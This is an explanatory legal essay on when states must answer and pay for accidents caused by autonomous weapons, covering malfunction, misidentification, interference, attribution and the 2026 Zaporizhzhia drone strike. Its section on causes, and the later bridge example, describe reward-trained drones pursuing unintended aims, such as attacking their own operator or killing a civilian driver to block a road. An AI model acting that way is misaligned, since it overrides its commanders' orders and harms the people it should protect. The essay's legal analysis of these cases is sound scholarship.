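# State responsibility and compensation for accidents caused by autonomous weapons

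## What is an autonomous weapon accident, and what does the law of state responsibility do about it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies and air defence units have used such weapons for decades to stop incoming missiles, and armies now also have drones that can recognise and strike a target without contact with a pilot. These weapons sometimes hit people or things that nobody meant to hit. State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a country must answer for such harm and what it owes, which may include compensation. It applies alongside criminal law, under which courts punish individuals for war crimes.

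"Accident" has no technical definition in this field. Here it means harm that the state using the weapon did not intend, whether or not the state broke the law. Much of the difficulty is in determining whether it did. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) found in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that autonomous weapons make it harder to tell a blameless accident from a violation.

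### Which weapons count

The oldest examples are defensive. The US Navy began fitting the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to its ships in 1980. In automatic mode the gun tracks an incoming missile or aircraft and opens fire without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. The Patriot air defence missile has an automatic mode too. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

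More recent examples are small drones with onboard AI, which matter most where jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone able to attack with no data link to its operator, but the panel did not show that one had killed anyone in that mode. AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries are already developing and using weapons that select targets and apply force on their own. But much of what people describe as AI warfare in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza is what ThePrint, an Indian news site, calls semi-autonomous. If the software only recommends a target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not autonomous in the sense used here.

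According to Bo and colleagues, the Phalanx and the AI drone both use a target profile, a set of sensor readings that the designers and users fix in advance. The surroundings then trigger the attack. The people who launch the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when, and the last human decision may come long before the strike.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, but for most of that time they could not agree on a definition. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, adopted a report on its three years of talks, as EJIL: Talk! recounted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination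 of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Hours before the adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that the final wording depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or main function but did not adopt them. On that reading, an air defence gun with an automatic mode belongs in the category even if its crew usually fires it by hand. The chair also said that a weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. It stays inside if they give it only a class of targets and it determines which objects to strike.

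None of this is binding. Turkey's delegate put on record that the text creates no new legal obligations. In November the treaty's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Accidents with autonomous weapons therefore fall under general rules, most of which predate the weapons.

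### Four causes of accidental harm

Those rules treat an accident differently depending on why it happened, and four causes need separate names.

A **malfunction** is a hardware or software fault that makes a system depart from its specification. In October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a computerised anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired on its own side, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but South African investigators blamed a mechanical failure.

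**Misidentification** happens when a system working exactly as built takes a protected person or object for a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, gives an example in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026): a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, goes back to carrying only civilians, and is still on the target list when the weapon strikes. Nothing has broken. The assumption behind the profile has simply gone out of date. The ICRC therefore wanted states to limit autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, a restriction that had appeared in earlier drafts and was missing from the one before the experts in August 2026. A real case with the same mechanism dates from June 1996, when the Phalanx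 on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American attack aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. (Both crew members survived. An allied warplane does not have the legal protection of a civilian bus, but the gun's error was of the same kind.)

In **misaligned behaviour**, a system without any fault pursues an aim, or uses means, that its commanders did not intend. This may happen even when its sensors have described the scene correctly. In the usual example, which is hypothetical, a drone that earns points for destroying missile sites attacks its own operator because the operator keeps calling off strikes. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI testing and operations in the US Air Force, described this case in 2023. He later said that it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. Misaligned behaviour is more likely in a system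 that has learned its behaviour from data or rewards than in a gun that follows a short list of fixed rules, because the developers of a learned system cannot write out in advance everything it will do.

The last cause is **hostile interference**, in which an enemy causes harm by jamming, deceiving or taking over the system. In August 2025 an attack drone came down in a field in Estonia, hurting nobody. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for Russia that Russian jamming had pushed off course. A drone flying to preset coordinates is not an autonomous weapon, but jamming can mislead an autonomous one in the same way. An enemy can also exploit image recognition, because small changes to a camera's image can make the software mislabel an object. If an enemy makes an ambulance register as a tank this way, the accident counts as hostile interference rather than misidentification,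 because the enemy caused the error.

Real accidents can combine these causes, and investigators may not be able to separate them afterwards.

### How the Articles on State Responsibility work

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, sets out the general law. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, took more than four decades to complete the Articles. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as a statement of customary law, which binds every state.

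The Articles contain no rules about weapons. International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set obligations, from secondary rules, which govern what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. The duties not to make civilians the object of an attack and to take all feasible precautions before attacking are primary rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The Articles are secondary rules, so they don't by themselves determine whether a given strike was unlawful.

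Under Article 1 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Article 2 defines such an act as conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Suppose an army launches a drone with instructions to destroy military vehicles in a valley, and the drone destroys the bus in the ICRC's example an hour after the soldiers have got off.

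Attribution is the legal step that treats conduct as the act of a state. Under the International Law Commission's Article 7, what an army does in its official capacity counts as the state's own conduct, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. There is a separate dispute over whether this rule covers a choice the drone made after launch.

Breach is harder to establish, because the passengers' deaths do not prove it. A lawyer has to name an obligation and show how the state's conduct fell short of it. For example, the planners might have failed to check who was using the bus, or they might have been able to shorten the time between the last check and the strike or keep the drone away from the road. If they did everything feasible, the state may have broken no rule. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* passes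 over this step too quickly. It rightly holds that AI leaves the two conditions of Article 2 unchanged, but then treats the harm to civilians from Israel's use of AI in Gaza as itself a violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Such harm may be strong evidence of a violation, but the violation itself has to lie in how the army chose, checked or carried out its attacks.

If both elements are present, new duties arise at once. Under Article 30, the state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing, and must offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if circumstances so require. These duties could matter more for autonomous weapons than for a soldier's mistake, because every drone with the same software and target profile may repeat the error. The state could comply by withdrawing the profile, or by grounding the fleet until engineers have corrected it. Under Article 31,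 the state must also make full reparation for the injury it caused, which includes both material and moral damage. Reparation takes three forms. Restitution restores the situation that existed before, which is possible for a seized ship but not for a dead passenger. Compensation is money for losses that can be assessed financially. Satisfaction covers what money does not make good, for instance through an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

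The state whose nationals died on the bus can normally demand all this. Other states may sometimes act too, because many duties under humanitarian law protect a collective interest. Zigane argues from this that any state may invoke responsibility for unlawful uses of military AI.

### Fault and damage

The Articles contain no general requirement of damage or of fault, meaning intention or carelessness on the part of a state's agents. Whether either is required depends on the obligation in question, and some obligations do require fault. The Articles therefore do not make a state pay whenever its weapon kills the wrong person. That would be strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone broke a rule or was careless.

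Proportionality, for example, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, so a strike that turns out far worse than anyone could reasonably have expected does not break that rule. The duty to take precautions requires only what is feasible. Bo and colleagues describe an ongoing disagreement over whether the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers honest mistakes or only deliberate attacks.

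A state can commit a wrongful act without causing damage. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon. A party that fields an autonomous weapon without such a review has committed a wrongful act before the weapon has hurt anyone. It owes compensation, however, only if there is a loss.

The four causes raise different issues under this scheme. Misidentification mostly raises the issue of breach, which depends on whether the profile and the checks were good enough. A malfunction raises the same issue earlier, in testing and maintenance, but the state can also plead it as an excuse. The state can plead hostile interference as an excuse too, and add that somebody else caused the harm. Attribution looks least secure for misaligned behaviour, because no human chose what the system did.

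### Responsibility, liability and gifts

Lawyers use "responsibility" only for the consequences of a wrongful act. "Liability", in the stricter usage, is a duty to pay for harm that a state has caused lawfully. States have accepted this duty in a few fields. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if no one proves the state was careless. No comparable treaty covers weapons in war.

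That gap matters greatly because humanitarian law permits some civilian deaths. An autonomous weapon might destroy an ammunition depot and kill two people on the road outside. If the planners expected roughly that harm and reasonably judged it proportionate, the attack may well be lawful. If it is, the Articles give the families' government no claim to reparation. The same applies to the passengers' families in the bus case if the army took every feasible precaution and broke no other rule.

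States do sometimes pay in such cases, or in cases where they refuse to say whether they broke the law. An ex gratia payment is one a state makes without admitting a legal duty to pay. The United States used the term in 1988 when it offered money to the families of the passengers on Iran Air flight 655, an airliner that a US cruiser had shot down. The label may matter less to a family than the sum, but it matters a great deal legally, because the payer keeps control over whether to pay, whom and how much, and later claimants cannot cite the payment as proof that they are entitled to one. The label does not show that the conduct was lawful, since a government can choose it to avoid saying whether it was. For the same reason, a long list of payments after mistaken attacks is weak evidence that states believe the law obliges them to pay.

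### The wartime duty to pay

Two treaty rules state the duty directly for armed conflict. Article 3 of Hague Convention IV, the 1907 treaty on land warfare, makes a warring state that violates the annexed regulations "liable to pay compensation" if the case demands. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule almost word for word for violations of the Geneva Conventions and of the Protocol itself. Despite the word "liable", both rules apply only when there is a violation, so they concern responsibility in the sense just given and do not cover lawful accidents.

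Both articles also make the state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". An autonomous weapon is not a person, but the people who program, launch and supervise it often belong to those forces. The United States, Israel and Turkey have never become parties to the Protocol. The Hague rule binds more states because its substance has become customary law. Neither article was written for civil wars, and the treaty rules for those wars contain no equivalent.

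Both articles are rules between states. The claim they clearly create belongs to a government, which may pursue it, trade it away in a peace settlement or let it lapse. National courts have had to consider whether injured people can themselves rely on these articles.

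## Why does criminal law leave most of these accidents without a remedy?

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians by accident, there is usually nobody to prosecute, because the law of war crimes mainly punishes people for harm they meant to cause or knew would follow. Most of the public argument about these weapons is about which person to prosecute, but the wartime duty to pay falls on states.

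### Intent and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), a defendant must by default have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the defendant must have either meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges held that the second alternative requires something close to certainty and that accepting a risk is not enough.

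Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required state of mind. An officer who honestly mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier has therefore not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, even if the officer was careless.

Additional Protocol I is somewhat wider. Its Article 85 covers attacks on civilians that are committed "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, which means foreseeing possible harm and going ahead anyway, but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. In 2007 it convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges found that the attack was on civilians partly because the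 rockets were too inaccurate to hit any particular target in the city. A prosecutor could apply the same reasoning to an officer who sends an unreliable autonomous drone into a crowded town.

Suppose tests have shown that a drone's software mistakes one bus in twenty for a military truck, and an officer still launches it over a road that buses use. The officer has foreseen a risk, so the recklessness reading might support a conviction. Article 30 probably would not, since the software will most likely classify any single bus correctly. But if errors are independent, the software is more than 99% likely to misclassify at least one of a hundred buses. It is unclear whether a court would count that as knowledge, because prosecutors normally charge particular attacks rather than a campaign's error rate. If the tests had missed the flaw, the officer would be innocent on either reading.

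Human mistakes also often go unpunished because nobody intended the harm. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building. US investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but had not committed a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none.

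### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. A prosecutor has to show that a subordinate under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known of it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, treats the weapon as the commander's subordinate and finds four obstacles to holding the commander criminally responsible. First, a machine cannot have a criminal state of mind, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Second, the commander may have had no warning. Third, nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Fourth, the commander loses effective control if communications fail.

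The first obstacle comes from treating the drone as the subordinate. If the soldier who launched it is the subordinate, the doctrine works as it does for any other weapon. But that rarely helps after an accident, because the soldier has usually committed no crime either. The second obstacle looks weaker once a drone has made its first known error. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same programming. It probably should, at least for errors of the same kind, since the copies share the flaw. A commander who kept flying them would have a much weaker defence.

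### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. That evening the head of the regional military administration counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, as bigmir)net reported in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026).

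The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap attack drone that looks like a small model aeroplane. According to *NYT* (2026), the exiled Russian news site Meduza's summary of the investigation, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found that they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

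The experts concluded from this that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the end of the flight the onboard AI picked the final target, probably propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and blew up there before reaching the tanks.

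Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, as Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* noted, and the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed the reporters wreckage from two other drones, but the newspaper did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people. The evidence that software chose the target is the code. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a link.

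Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, announced that Russia was using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers around the city. But according to *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026), he had earlier said that full autonomy in such a drone might come in the near future.

Accounts also differ on who chose the tanks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says the operators programmed the drone to destroy them, whereas Meduza and The Insider say the AI chose them. The difference affects classification because a weapon may fall outside the UN expert group's description if its planners chose the specific targets. Russia could argue that they did so here.

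Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. They were probably not the first such deaths in the war, since Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier.

The cause of the crash is also uncertain. The drone may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked to specification but been unable to handle that kind of obstacle. Misidentification was probably not the cause, because nothing suggests that the drone took the building for a tank.

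The strike is a weaker example of a gap in criminal law than it seems. Commentators cite it as a case in which nobody intended the deaths, but people chose the petrol station as a target. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* that Russian attacks had already hit petrol stations in the days before. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime whatever the software does in the last few seconds. The defence would be stronger if the planners believed that this station fuelled Ukrainian forces. To convict them over the three deaths, a prosecutor would then have to prove, for instance, that they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

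Those planners are hard to find. In June 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors named ten Russian servicemen as suspects, in their absence, over drone attacks on civilians in Kherson in which pilots could watch their victims through a camera. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* points out that such footage can help show what an operator knew and which target the operator selected. A drone that transmits nothing leaves no such recording at the operator's end. Slugger O'Toole's *why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) argues that even the Kherson cases can go no further than naming the suspects, because there is no realistic prospect of bringing one to trial in The Hague.

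### Is the gap a reason for a ban?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that there would usually be no one to punish when an autonomous weapon did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, such as shooting a soldier who is surrendering. The machine has no intent, and its operator and commander will usually have neither ordered nor foreseen the act. Programmers and operators could also blame each other. Criminal law would therefore neither deter the next attack nor give victims the sense that anyone had condemned the wrong. Human Rights Watch called on states to prohibit the weapons rather than regulate them, because it expected armies to stretch any permission for limited use, as they had with cluster munitions.

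Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, had already replied to the organisation's previous report, from 2012, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argued that a human can still be responsible for an engagement in which no human took part. In his view, someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is a commander who should have known of the programming and did nothing. Schmitt also objected that critics were confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons.

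Schmitt is right about culpable users, but the examples all involve someone who did wrong, so they do not answer Human Rights Watch's concern about harm that nobody foresaw. However, an unforeseen killing with an ordinary missile is usually not a crime either, which weakens the organisation's own argument. Autonomy increases the number of such cases and may make guilt harder to prove in others, but such cases already existed. The gap in criminal liability is therefore a fairly weak argument for a ban by itself, though there are others, such as the moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

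In an op-ed written in November 2026, just before that month's review conference, Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that Schmitt's position does not hold when a drone flies behind enemy lines without contact, since nobody can check afterwards what it saw or aimed at. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim", and calls for enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

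This moves the debate in a useful direction, but states already owe more than it suggests. They must take feasible precautions whether or not any individual intended harm, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that a strike without proper verification could violate that duty. The main thing missing is a way to enforce it. Company liability would be a bigger change, because military contractors have legal protection in some countries.

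### What a conviction would leave unsettled

Even if Ukraine captured the officer who programmed the drone and a court convicted that officer, the families might receive nothing. The ICC can order a convicted person to pay reparations, but most defendants have little money. In 2017 it awarded $250 each to 297 victims of an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. The militia leader it had convicted, Germain Katanga, was penniless, so the court turned to a trust fund for the money. A state such as Russia has far more money, and under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, prosecuting an individual does not affect the state's responsibility.

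Human Rights Watch wrote that responsibility could "relatively easily" be assigned to the state using the weapon, and then concentrated on individuals. It also held, correctly, that compensation cannot replace deterrence and retribution, but punishing someone does not compensate the victims. Assigning responsibility to the state may also be harder than Human Rights Watch suggested, because a choice that software makes after launch may not count as the state's own act. The lawyer Paola Gaeta has raised this issue for state responsibility as well as criminal law.

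Many harmful mistakes are not crimes. Euromaidan Press' *Repeated Russian missile-targeting failures may themselves violate the laws of war* (2026) discusses an investigation of four Russian missile strikes that found a war crime in only one and left the other three unresolved. Volodymyr Hryshko, whom the article quotes, argues that a recurring failure to take feasible precautions may violate the laws of war even if nobody specifically intended to harm civilians. It remains to be settled when an honest mistake puts a state in breach, whether the state can avoid responsibility by blaming a malfunction or enemy jamming, and whether it should pay even without a breach, as under Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts".

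No one could plausibly be prosecuted for some of the decisions that matter most. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article by Burak Oktenli, points out that engineers and commanders fix the rule by which a swarm of drones reaches a joint decision long before it flies. They might require each drone to confirm its own target, or let one lead drone choose for the rest, in which case the others repeat its errors. A poor choice at that stage, or a test that nobody ran, may contribute to deaths years later without being anyone's war crime. Individual blame is even harder to assign for a drone like the Molniya, which CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites as a design that began in rapid experiments by civilian engineers, outside the formal defence industry. A claim against a state can treat all these steps as one failure,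 but the claimant would still need a body able to hear it and a way to prove what happened inside the software.

The debate over prosecution also leaves out losses other than civilian deaths and injuries. The strike in Zaporizhzhia damaged the petrol station and several cars, as Шподарева reported in *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). Such accidental damage is rarely a crime, but somebody has to pay for the repairs. The law of war crimes also generally doesn't protect soldiers from their own side's weapons or an ally's. The *Yugiri* accident destroyed a United States warplane but involved no war crime, so criminal law doesn't settle what one ally owes another for such a loss.

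## Is the machine's conduct the state's conduct?

When a country's armed forces launch an autonomous weapon, the strike is very probably the state's act, even if the software chose a target that the commanders had ruled out. Most of the detailed legal work supports this conclusion, but for different reasons, and the reasoning affects what a claimant has to prove afterwards. Attribution is less certain when someone else operates the weapon, takes it over or helps to aim it.

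### The army as an organ of the state

Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whatever the organ's function or rank. Armies, ministries, courts and police forces are all organs. The official commentary, in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), makes no exception for junior officials. A private who launches a drone on duty therefore acts for the state just as a general does.

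Article 7's rule that a state is responsible for soldiers acting officially, even when they disobey orders, is much older than the Articles. In 1880, Mexican troops were sent to stop a mob from attacking three Americans in the town of Angangueo, but they opened fire on the Americans' house. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1926. It reasoned that soldiers who commit such wrongs are always breaking some order, so a defence of disobedience would leave states with no liability for those wrongs.

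Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a state responsible for "all acts" by its soldiers in wartime, may cover even what they do as private individuals. Iwan-Sojka (2024), in *Responsibility of war industry for lethal autonomous weapons systems*, reads it this way because states control their soldiers more strictly than other officials and soldiers at war are rarely off duty. On that reading, a state would be responsible if a soldier used an army drone to settle a personal feud.

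These rules all concern people. Suppose an army sends a drone to stop military vehicles from crossing a bridge, with orders to leave civilian traffic alone. During training, the software received points for every hour a bridge stayed closed. The drone correctly identifies a lorry as civilian but destroys it because the wreck will block the road, killing the driver. This is misaligned behaviour because no soldier decided to attack the lorry and the orders forbade it.

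### Where is the human act?

Berenice Boutin, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that attribution depends on human conduct and that this conduct must have helped to cause the breach. An operator who has two seconds to abort an attack, or who approves recommendations without a real way to check them, may contribute very little. Boutin therefore looks to earlier decisions. For an air defence gun in automatic mode, the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. In the lorry case, it might be that of the officials who accepted a drone trained to keep bridges closed but did not test how it would do so. These people also belong to state organs, so Article 4 applies.

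Gaeta (2024) replies in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the law contains no such causal test. The Commission's rules on attribution follow the work of Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who drafted much of the early text. Ago described attribution as a normative operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A state has no body, so the law has to specify whose conduct counts as the state's. Gaeta considers it enough that the people who used the weapon were performing a state function. She treats the weapon as their tool and attributes an attack made with it to the state, including any unintended results.

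The International Law Commission's commentary supports Gaeta on causation, describing attribution as based on legal criteria and not on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". Gaeta also points out that the rules on attacks bind the warring parties directly. By contrast, the law of the sea obliges states to require a ship's master to rescue people in distress, so lawyers have debated whether that duty applies to a ship with no master on board. The ban on attacking civilians raises no such debate because it binds the state whether or not a soldier is present.

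Gaeta also objects that Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link to the state for highly automated weapons but doubts it for fully autonomous ones. The criticism is fair, but Gaeta and Boutin disagree less than it suggests. Gaeta takes Boutin's doubts to cover any weapon that an operator cannot stop, whereas Boutin is discussing hypothetical future systems, perhaps sentient ones, and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. For weapons that exist now, both would attribute the attack on the lorry to the state.

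Naval mines are a useful precedent. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, held the United States responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, although nobody had selected the ships that set them off. The Court based its decision on who had laid the mines and did not ask separately whether each explosion was an American act. The case shows that a state can be responsible for a weapon whose victims nobody chose, though a mine doesn't depart from its orders as the drone at the bridge did.

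Gaeta's position is weaker for highly autonomous weapons. Ago wrote that only the action or omission of individuals can be attributed to a state, so Gaeta also needs a human act. That act is the launch, and Gaeta has to treat whatever the machine does afterward as part of it. This would be harder to accept for a machine that patrolled for a year and rewrote its own targeting rules than for a drone that flies for an hour.

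### The commander's decision or the strike itself

*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which an automatic gun guards a military base. Fighters attack a nearby village after dark, and villagers carrying machetes for protection flee across the fields towards the base. They do not respond to lights and audio warnings. The gun classifies them as attackers and fires without waiting for anyone to confirm the target.

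Pacholska finds the state responsible because its commander chose to use a gun that would fire without confirmation. People who plan or decide on an attack must verify targets and take precautions, and they cannot meet these duties if they cannot foresee that the weapon will engage only lawful targets. The commander is part of a state organ, so the wrongful decision is the state's. A claimant does not have to prove that the commander was culpable.

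In this example Gaeta would reach the same result, but by treating the strike as the state's conduct. The difference would matter in the bridge case if the army had tested the drone thoroughly and nobody could have predicted that it would use a lorry as a barricade. The decision to deploy it may then have been blameless, so a claimant who relied on that decision could not show a breach, while one who relied on the strike could still argue that the state attacked a lorry its own weapon had identified as civilian. Whether that is enough depends on what the ban on attacking civilians requires. Pacholska thinks that honest and reasonable mistakes do not violate it, but Gaeta disagrees.

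Pacholska proposes changing the law so that fully autonomous weapons count as agents of the state, with Article 4 applying to them much as it does to organs. She defines these weapons as learning systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, and wrote in 2022 that none existed. She wants the law to be fair to commanders. If the state is responsible only through the commander's wrongful decision, an officer might face disciplinary or criminal proceedings over a weapon that had passed its legal review and then failed in conditions like those it was tested in.

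This reason is not very persuasive. A state can be responsible even if no court or army punishes an individual, and a claimant can also rely on the conduct of testers, planners and procurement officials. The legal basis is strained too. Pacholska relies on a 1949 ICJ opinion about the United Nations, which defined an agent as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska argues that nothing in this definition prevents extending it to objects, but the word "person" seems a considerable obstacle.

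Calling the weapon an agent could even help the state, because a government might argue that its agent had made a reasonable mistake, as a soldier might, given the sensor data it had. If the weapon is only a tool, its "reasonableness" is irrelevant, and the inquiry concerns the people who built, tested and launched it.

### Can a machine disobey orders under Article 7?

Article 7 covers state organs, and persons or entities empowered to exercise governmental authority. Under Article 4, a body is an organ if the state's own law gives it that status, so in theory a government could pass a law making a drone an organ, though none appears to have done so. Iwan-Sojka nevertheless treats a weapon's pre-programmed instructions as instructions under Article 7, so that the state is responsible when the weapon departs from them.

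The result is sensible, but the reasoning is unnecessary because the drone at the bridge had no legal authority to exceed. The soldiers who launched it were using their own authority, and what the software did later cannot turn their launch into a private act. Article 7 matters when a human disobeys, for example when a sergeant switches a drone to autonomous mode in a town where the army has forbidden it. The state is still responsible for the sergeant's conduct.

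A badly drafted treaty could weaken this protection. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a text under which a state would answer for harm that an autonomous cyber weapon caused "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that the harm resulted from an action outside the programmed limits and that the system had scored well enough on a scale of human control. The draft is meant to strengthen accountability, and it rightly makes the state responsible even if no human chose the individual target. But misaligned behaviour may fall outside the authorised parameters. Article 4 contains no such exception for a weapon that a state's own forces deploy.

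### Why control is the wrong test for a state's own weapon

*The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Castel and Castel, 2016) raises the main doubt about attribution. It says that proving attribution could be "a difficult or even an impossible task" once fully autonomous machines are no longer under the state's direct and effective, or operational, control. It cites Article 8 but does not develop the argument, and it is mostly about machines more intelligent than humans.

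Article 8 attributes the conduct of a person or group outside the state's own organs to the state if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ had to decide whether the United States was responsible for everything done by the contras, the rebels it supported. It held that financing, training and equipping them, and even selecting their targets, was not enough. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in the case of Duško Tadić, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

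The test is demanding because rebels have aims of their own. The International Law Commission explained that attribution is limited partly to recognise "the autonomy of persons acting on their own account". A drone does not act on its own account in this sense. If a court declined to attribute a drone's attack to the army that launched it, there might be nobody to hold responsible, whereas a rebel, and sometimes a rebel movement, can still be held responsible when a court declines to attribute the rebel's crime to a foreign sponsor.

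Applying Article 8 to a state's own weapons would also reward the state for giving up control of them. An army could reduce the state's responsibility by removing a drone's antenna, as Russia did with the Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia. Article 8's test would be hardest to meet when a weapon did not follow its instructions.

Boutin suggests Article 8, perhaps together with Article 7, as a fallback for hypothetical future systems, but worries that this would treat machines as if they had legal or moral standing. Gaeta correctly objects that Article 7 extends only to the actors covered by Articles 4 to 6. A state that gives lawful instructions to private people is not normally responsible if they carry them out unlawfully, so the fallback might not cover a machine that disobeyed its instructions.

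*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that Article 4 is the right starting point when a military command fields an autonomous cyber weapon. It argues that bringing in Article 8 makes the case against the state needlessly harder to prove. The UN expert group's 2022 report affirmed that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, but this does not settle which rule makes an act the state's.

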